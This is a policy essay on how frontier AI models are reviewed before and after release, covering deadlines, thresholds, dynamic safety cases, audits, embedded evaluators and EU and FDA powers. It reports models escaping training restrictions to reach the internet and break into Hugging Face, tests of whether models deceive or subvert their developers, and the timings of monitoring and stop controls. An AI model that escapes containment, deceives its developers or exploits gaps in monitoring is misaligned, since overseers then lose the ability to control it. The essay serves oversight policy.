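Reviews also depend on the staff who carry them out. The federal testing centre CAISI, renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported in November that it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. The June order gives the sorting decision to the better-funded NSA, which has less reason to look for dangers outside its own field.

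### When the time runs out

The usefulness of a review deadline depends on what happens when the government misses it. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could release its model if the government failed to finish the review in time. In the EU, a crop company whose review runs late has to keep waiting.

American drug law once allowed release by default. Under the 1938 Act, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within the review period. In September 1960 a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, found the evidence unsatisfactory and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the review period each time. In late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and the company withdrew its application the next March. The 1962 amendments ended automatic clearance. Kelsey's caution prevented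 a disaster, but it also showed that the FDA could extend the deadline by declaring an application incomplete. An AI regulator with a release-by-default rule would be tempted to do the same.

Suppose an agency can review two models at a time and takes 30 days over each, so it finishes about 24 a year, while developers submit 36. If a missed deadline means automatic release, about 12 models a year go out without a finished review. If it means refusal, the queue grows by 12 a year. Release by default also rewards a developer that is slow to hand over access, unless the clock stops while the agency waits. Refusal by default rewards an agency that puts off hard decisions, as the European Commission did with maize 1507.

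If a review deadline passes without a decision, the better default probably depends on whether a mistaken release can be undone. Releasing the model is tolerable for most closed models. For open-weight models, or any model that has already scored above a danger threshold, it would make more sense to withhold release until someone decides.

Congress could also limit how long a hold lasts. Under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a provisional emergency order would lapse after 45 days, and a final order after 90 unless the Commerce Secretary makes a fresh finding of danger. Together the two orders could last 135 days, almost three typical leads. The developer could ask for a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Section 8 would become the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That would make a repeat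 of the June suspension harder, although officials might try to describe their concern as something else.

Requiring a court order for a hold, an idea in Anthropic's draft legislation, would better protect developers from arbitrary holds. It would suit a case like the June jailbreak, where the dispute was over how serious the problem was. However, judges would depend on the same classified tests and uncertain evidence as the agency, and a developer could release a model's weights openly while the hold awaited a ruling.

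### Thresholds that miss dangerous models

The June order uses only hacking ability to decide which models it covers. A model that was unusually good at designing pathogens but mediocre at hacking would fall below the threshold, so the government would have no reason to look at it under the order. The order also relies on developers to come forward, and one that never asks whether its model is covered may never be told.

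Thresholds based on money have different gaps. An early version of the FRONTIER Act used only revenue and so missed well-funded laboratories that had nothing to sell, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*. The version introduced in July added spending but kept a revenue test. A laboratory that spent $3 billion on a powerful model and sold nothing would still have only the lowest tier's duties. The main one is to publish a report when it deploys the model, so the public would learn nothing from its published reports about a model it kept for its own research. The emergency power would still apply, but officials would have to know there was a reason to use it.

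The July bill would let the new regulator raise its thresholds but not lower them. That makes sense if the worry is that ordinary models will soon need 10²⁶ training operations and overwhelm the agency. But if better algorithms put dangerous abilities into smaller models, as *Certified Safe* warned and as the estimated training computation of Kimi K2.5 suggests, the agency could anticipate a dangerous model and have no authority to include it.

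The AI Kill Switch Act is worded so narrowly that it could fail at its own purpose. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu and a Republican colleague introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a serious incident. But an incident counts only if it happens outside structured testing, and the attack began during a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released. The bill also covers a system only if its operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Unless officials treated a whole product line as one system, a new model would be exempt during the weeks when it led the field.

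## Review that continues after release

Officials learned of the jailbreak in Claude Fable 5 only after its release. Continuous review tries to deal with such faults by repeating reports, tests and monitoring for as long as a model is in use, in place of a single decision before release. A complete scheme has four parts:

1. a baseline assessment of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work
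2. triggers, which are events that require a new assessment, such as a new tool or a serious incident
3. monitoring of the model in use
4. power to restrict or withdraw the model

Monitors need a baseline to tell whether a model has got worse, and finding a fault achieves little if nobody can act on it. The Commerce Department had the power to restrict Claude Fable 5 but had published no triggers for doing so, so Anthropic's customers couldn't know what would start or end a suspension.

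### Safety cases that change with the system

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. UK AISI breaks it down into a precise claim about what "safe" means, the evidence, and an argument linking the two. The argument applies only to the system it describes, but AI developers keep changing their systems. In a dynamic safety case, the developer links each claim to something it can measure and reopens the argument when a measurement crosses a preset limit.

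*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sets out a pattern for review after release that includes comparing each version with the previous one, setting alert thresholds and being able to return to an older version. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), which examines Google DeepMind's argument that a model cannot work covertly against its developer, adds that a safety case needs explicit limits, such as the model version and setting in which the argument holds.

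Suppose a company sells a chatbot that knows enough biology to be dangerous, and relies on safeguards to keep it from helping anyone make a pathogen. With invented numbers, its safety case might develop like this:

1. The company claims that an attacker would need at least 100 hours to get past the safeguards. The claim covers one version of the model, with web search on and code execution off.
2. Before release, testers spend 1,500 hours on the safeguards and find ten jailbreaks, or one per 150 hours. This is the baseline.
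3. After release, the testers keep trying. The company will reopen the case if their average falls below 100 hours.
4. In the second month a researcher publishes a new trick, and testers who use it get through in 20 hours. The claim is now false, so the company blocks biology questions while it improves the safeguards.
5. New tests give an average of 130 hours. The company records the date and the result, and unblocks the questions.
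6. In the fourth month the company wants to turn on code execution. The average hasn't moved, but the claim doesn't cover this setting, so the company has to test it first.

The company can finish each update in days or weeks without applying for a new permit. But unless a regulator sees the case, the company makes every judgement itself, including the choice of 100 hours.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) works through a similar case and treats review as an ongoing process. One reason is that the steps towards a weapon that don't involve AI may become easier. If they did, a jailbreak in the example would still take 130 hours but would do more harm, and no alert would go off. Someone therefore has to re-examine the assumptions from time to time, even when the measurements look fine.

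Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) find in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI differ from those in safety-critical industries, where the argument covers a system from its development to its use.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI proposed guidelines for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for succeeding. Nine days earlier, a model in training had reached the internet through a gap in its restrictions. The guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Among other things, developers should track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block the training run.

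OpenAI wants the paperwork for each run to amount to a safety case, but calls this "an aspirational north star" and says nobody can yet make one as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist would give their approval, and staff would record dissents, list the remaining risks and keep the ability to pause or roll back a run. The commentator thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks this would be far ahead of current practice, but wants OpenAI to count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stops it.

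The guidelines didn't cover the use of finished models, but OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, does. A model now has to pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before it is released to the public. The company monitors every internal use that involves tools, and most external uses.

OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a warning sign. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, they should pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing power needed to run the models. A central control can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese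 news report. If everyone keeps to these limits, a dangerous run lasts about an hour after the warning sign.

OpenAI replayed its records of the attack on Hugging Face through the new system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke in, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI had already studied the attack when it built the system. The September escape is a better test. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, more than a fifth of a typical lead.

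### Reports and audits at fixed intervals

Other schemes schedule reviews at regular intervals. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has called for a public Risk Report every three to six months since it was rewritten in February 2026. The report assesses the risks from the company's models and explains how its safeguards address them. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits of developers from 2028.

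The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a one-page voluntary agreement. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it, as did OpenAI's president. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Amazon's founder and the chief executives of Microsoft and AMD attended but didn't sign. Each signing company promised to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator would also check it, and an independent committee of the board would receive both sets of findings.

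On 3 December the companies and administration officials agreed on dates, according to CNA (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced a process for putting the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards, and it will aim to have convened the board committee.

The companies choose their own auditors, and the accord sets no common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The Cato Institute likes this flexibility because it avoids government licensing of auditors, and notes that the Federal Trade Commission might be able to punish a company that breaks a public promise. But nobody has settled what sanctions a signatory could face, whether a good audit would protect it, or what happens if a new developer never signs.

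The table compares each interval with the typical 49-day lead and the 70-day median gap between Anthropic's Opus models. It includes the updates that the EU Code of Practice requires for the most capable models.

| Scheme | Interval | Number of 49-day leads | Number of 70-day release gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | 3 to 6 months | 1.9 to 3.7 | 1.3 to 2.6 |
| EU Code reports | at most 6 months | up to 3.7 | up to 2.6 |
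| Illinois audits | 12 months | 7.4 | 5.2 |
| White House accord | 93 days from signing to the auditor deadline, with no set interval after that | 1.9 | 1.3 |

If each assessment covered only the models available on one day, a model that led for 49 days would have a 54% chance of being assessed during its lead under a three-month cycle, 27% under a six-month cycle and 13% under a yearly one. An annual audit could miss most leading models until after rivals had overtaken them. It would still suit things that change slowly, such as a developer's security or how well its staff follow their own rules. Checks of a new model's abilities need to be triggered by its release, whatever the audit schedule.

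The Illinois audits also start late. At the current rate, the lead will change hands about eight times before 2028 begins.

### Evaluators inside the company

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees. He made this the first step of a plan to slow AI progress, and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman pledged the same day that OpenAI would do so too. The other signatories of the White House accord have promised an outside auditor or evaluator, but that promise doesn't require comparable access.

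Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported that Anthropic pays for this work directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

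As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by evaluators new to it. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking to approve the full text of reports.

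On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR had started work inside the company. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, they have a desk, company equipment and about the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, conversations with lawyers or, in most cases, the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can black out passages in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive.

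OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Their work is narrower, as thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes:

- Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests missed.
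- Transluce, which studies how to evaluate AI, will spend six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests.
- Goodfire, which analyses the inner workings of models, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers to monitor and debug training.

None of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, and none has the access of an employee. Three recently fired OpenAI safety researchers, who had worked closely on METR's report about the Hugging Face attack, said the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide things. OpenAI presents the agreements as pilots, so broader ones may follow.

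METR's six people at Anthropic will also have a lot to read. A security executive says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside banks, but the executive notes that large banks get teams of resident examiners and rotating staff.

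### Government powers after release

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a provider. If those are not enough, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model through an API or its source code, or appoint independent experts to do so. It can then require the provider to follow the rules, add safeguards, restrict sales of the model, withdraw it or recall it. A company that refuses access or ignores a required measure risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

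The Commission therefore has the same kind of final say over a released model as over a new crop. But when it fails to decide, a crop such as maize 1507 stays off European fields, while an AI model stays on the market. Leaving models on the market in the meantime removes approval lag, but a Commission as hesitant about models as it has been about crops would rarely use its strongest powers.

The US FDA is considering whether to accept less evidence before approving medical devices that use generative AI, and so "accept greater premarket uncertainty", if monitoring after sale is more thorough. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes the proposal, which the agency issued for comment on 18 August and which is not official guidance. Manufacturers' tests before release would become the baseline. Manufacturers might then rerun those tests regularly,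 have independent clinicians review a sample of real answers, and watch for gradual changes in performance.

The amount of evidence would depend on how independently the device acts and how much damage a wrong answer could do. Advice on a poison ivy cream would rank low, and advice on adjusting an insulin dose would rank high. The FDA also asks what should happen when the underlying model's supplier changes it, as Google did when it redirected Gemini 2.5 Pro requests to a newer model.

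Innolitics, which helps companies obtain FDA clearance, strongly favours accepting less study before release in return for monitoring afterwards. It argues that a study before release measures one version, often months before launch, and that no study can predict every failure. But this exchange works only if manufacturers do the monitoring they promise, and five years after the FDA's 2008 drug approvals, companies had not finished most of the follow-up studies.

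The condition for a worthwhile delay, *p* × *H* > *c* × *L*, shows when this exchange makes sense. If a fault does *h* units of harm a day, takes *D* days to notice and *S* days to stop, the harm that an earlier review could have prevented is

*H* = *h* × (*D* + *S*)

Suppose a fault does 10 units of harm a day and would go unnoticed for 300 days without monitoring, so *H* is 3,000. If each day of delay does 1 unit of harm, a 30-day review is worthwhile if it catches such a fault in more than 1 model in 100. If monitoring lets the manufacturer stop the fault within six days, *H* falls to 60, and the review would have to catch one in more than half of all models. But monitoring makes no difference to a fault that does all 3,000 units of harm at once. The FDA's exchange makes sense for harm that builds up gradually and can be detected.

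Here is how the schemes compare on the four parts:

| Scheme | Baseline | Triggers | Monitoring in use | Who can restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety cases | yes | a move to the next stage, or an incident | yes, in most settings | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports | yes | mainly the calendar | not part of the report | Anthropic |
| Illinois audits | of the developer | the calendar | no | nobody, through the audit itself |
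| White House accord | left to the company | none set | by the company | the company |
| Embedded evaluators | can examine it | can propose a new assessment | can examine the records | nobody, though evaluators can publish |
| EU AI Act and Code | yes | changes that raise the risk, incidents and the calendar | mainly by the developer | the Commission |
| FDA discussion paper | yes | changes to the device, perhaps including its underlying model | yes | the FDA |

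Only the European and FDA schemes combine all four parts with a public authority that can act against the company's wishes, and the FDA has so far only asked for comment on the monitoring part.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Continuous review is much less effective for open-weight models. Anyone can establish a baseline and retest the model later, but nobody can monitor or recall private copies.

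One option is to release open-weight models in stages. The developer could offer a hosted version for 60 days, watch how it behaves, and publish the weights only if nothing serious turned up. Regulators could also act against hosting companies while someone still controlled the model. But monitoring a hosted version reveals little about what people could do after removing its safeguards, so it couldn't replace testing the model without them.

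Defenders of continuous review are right that it can protect ordinary businesses from failures such as bad advice or deleted files, because most businesses would use a hosted version and switch once they heard of the fault. But critics are right that it is a poor defence against deliberate misuse, because criminals don't need the latest version or a supplier's support, and they can learn from a warning after release which model to keep.

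### Harm that comes before the alarm

Monitoring is better than testing at finding rare faults. Testers who complete 3,000 runs have about a 3% chance of seeing a fault that appears in one run in 100,000. If a model handles a million conversations a day, the same fault appears about ten times a day, and a monitor that caught half of these cases would typically find the first within hours. Tests also take place in artificial settings. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it's very hard to generalize test results much beyond the settings that produced them.

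The objection to relying on monitoring is that the first case might be the catastrophe. Monitoring helps then only if there is enough time to respond between the first warning sign and the harm. In OpenAI's replay, that gap was more than 30 hours and the response took about one hour, but an attack that took ten minutes would be over before the first alert.

If a model helps someone make a biological weapon, the harm might come a year after the conversation, but withdrawing the model in the meantime wouldn't take back what the attacker had learned. Only a filter that blocked the answer, or an alert that led the police to the attacker, would help. Before release, a regulator should therefore demand good evidence about a model's biological knowledge and its safeguards. It can rely more on monitoring after release for fraud, unreliable advice and agents that exceed their instructions at work,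 provided that a person can undo what the agents did.

A model can also do damage while it is still inside the company, before anyone outside knows it exists. OpenAI's monitoring covers training and internal use, but government powers that begin at release do not.

### Who has to prove what

Continuous review can move the burden of proof from the company back to the authority. Under the AI Act, for example, the Commission can demand extra safeguards after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. Critics can fairly call this a return to the kind of regulation that American drug law moved away from after 1938.

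Permission to keep offering a model could expire unless the developer renews it. Interim FIPS certificates worked this way, since a vendor that wanted more than two years had to submit further evidence. For AI, a specific event could set the deadline. For example, a developer that added a risky tool might have 30 days to submit new test results or switch the tool off. If the agency was late in reviewing the results, the model could stay available for a limited time. Without that limit, a model could stay on sale for years because nobody had made a decision, as has happened with MON810.

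OpenAI has endorsed something similar for the development of more powerful models. On 30 November 2026 Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they cross agreed capability thresholds, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published, according to the same article. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.

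Putting the burden of proof on developers matters most when victims can't gather the evidence. A customer whose files disappear has a good idea of what went wrong and can complain, but someone whose hospital loses power in a cyberattack is unlikely to learn which model the attackers used or whether better safeguards would have stopped them. For harms like this, an authority that has to prove its case will usually act too late or not at all.

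### Evaluators who depend on the developer

An evaluator who relies on a developer for access, money or future work has a reason to be lenient. Common Criteria had this weakness because vendors paid the laboratories that tested their products. A defender of the scheme said every product had passed. NPR reports that AI evaluators are in a weak position because no uniform rules protect them.

METR's agreement with Anthropic partly addresses the objection because Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions, though it can decline to renew the arrangement. Apollo's agreement allows OpenAI to request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

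A regulator could weaken the dependence further by assigning evaluators itself and paying them from a levy on all developers. That would take time to set up, and the staff would probably come from the same few organisations, but a developer couldn't replace an evaluator whose findings it disliked.

An evaluator's lack of independence matters more when outsiders can't check its findings. Customers, journalists and academics can test a public model, so an evaluator who plays down its faults is likely to be found out. Outsiders can't check claims about a training run or about a model that only the developer's staff use. In those cases a dependent evaluator may be worse than none, because the public would trust a reassurance that nobody else could test.
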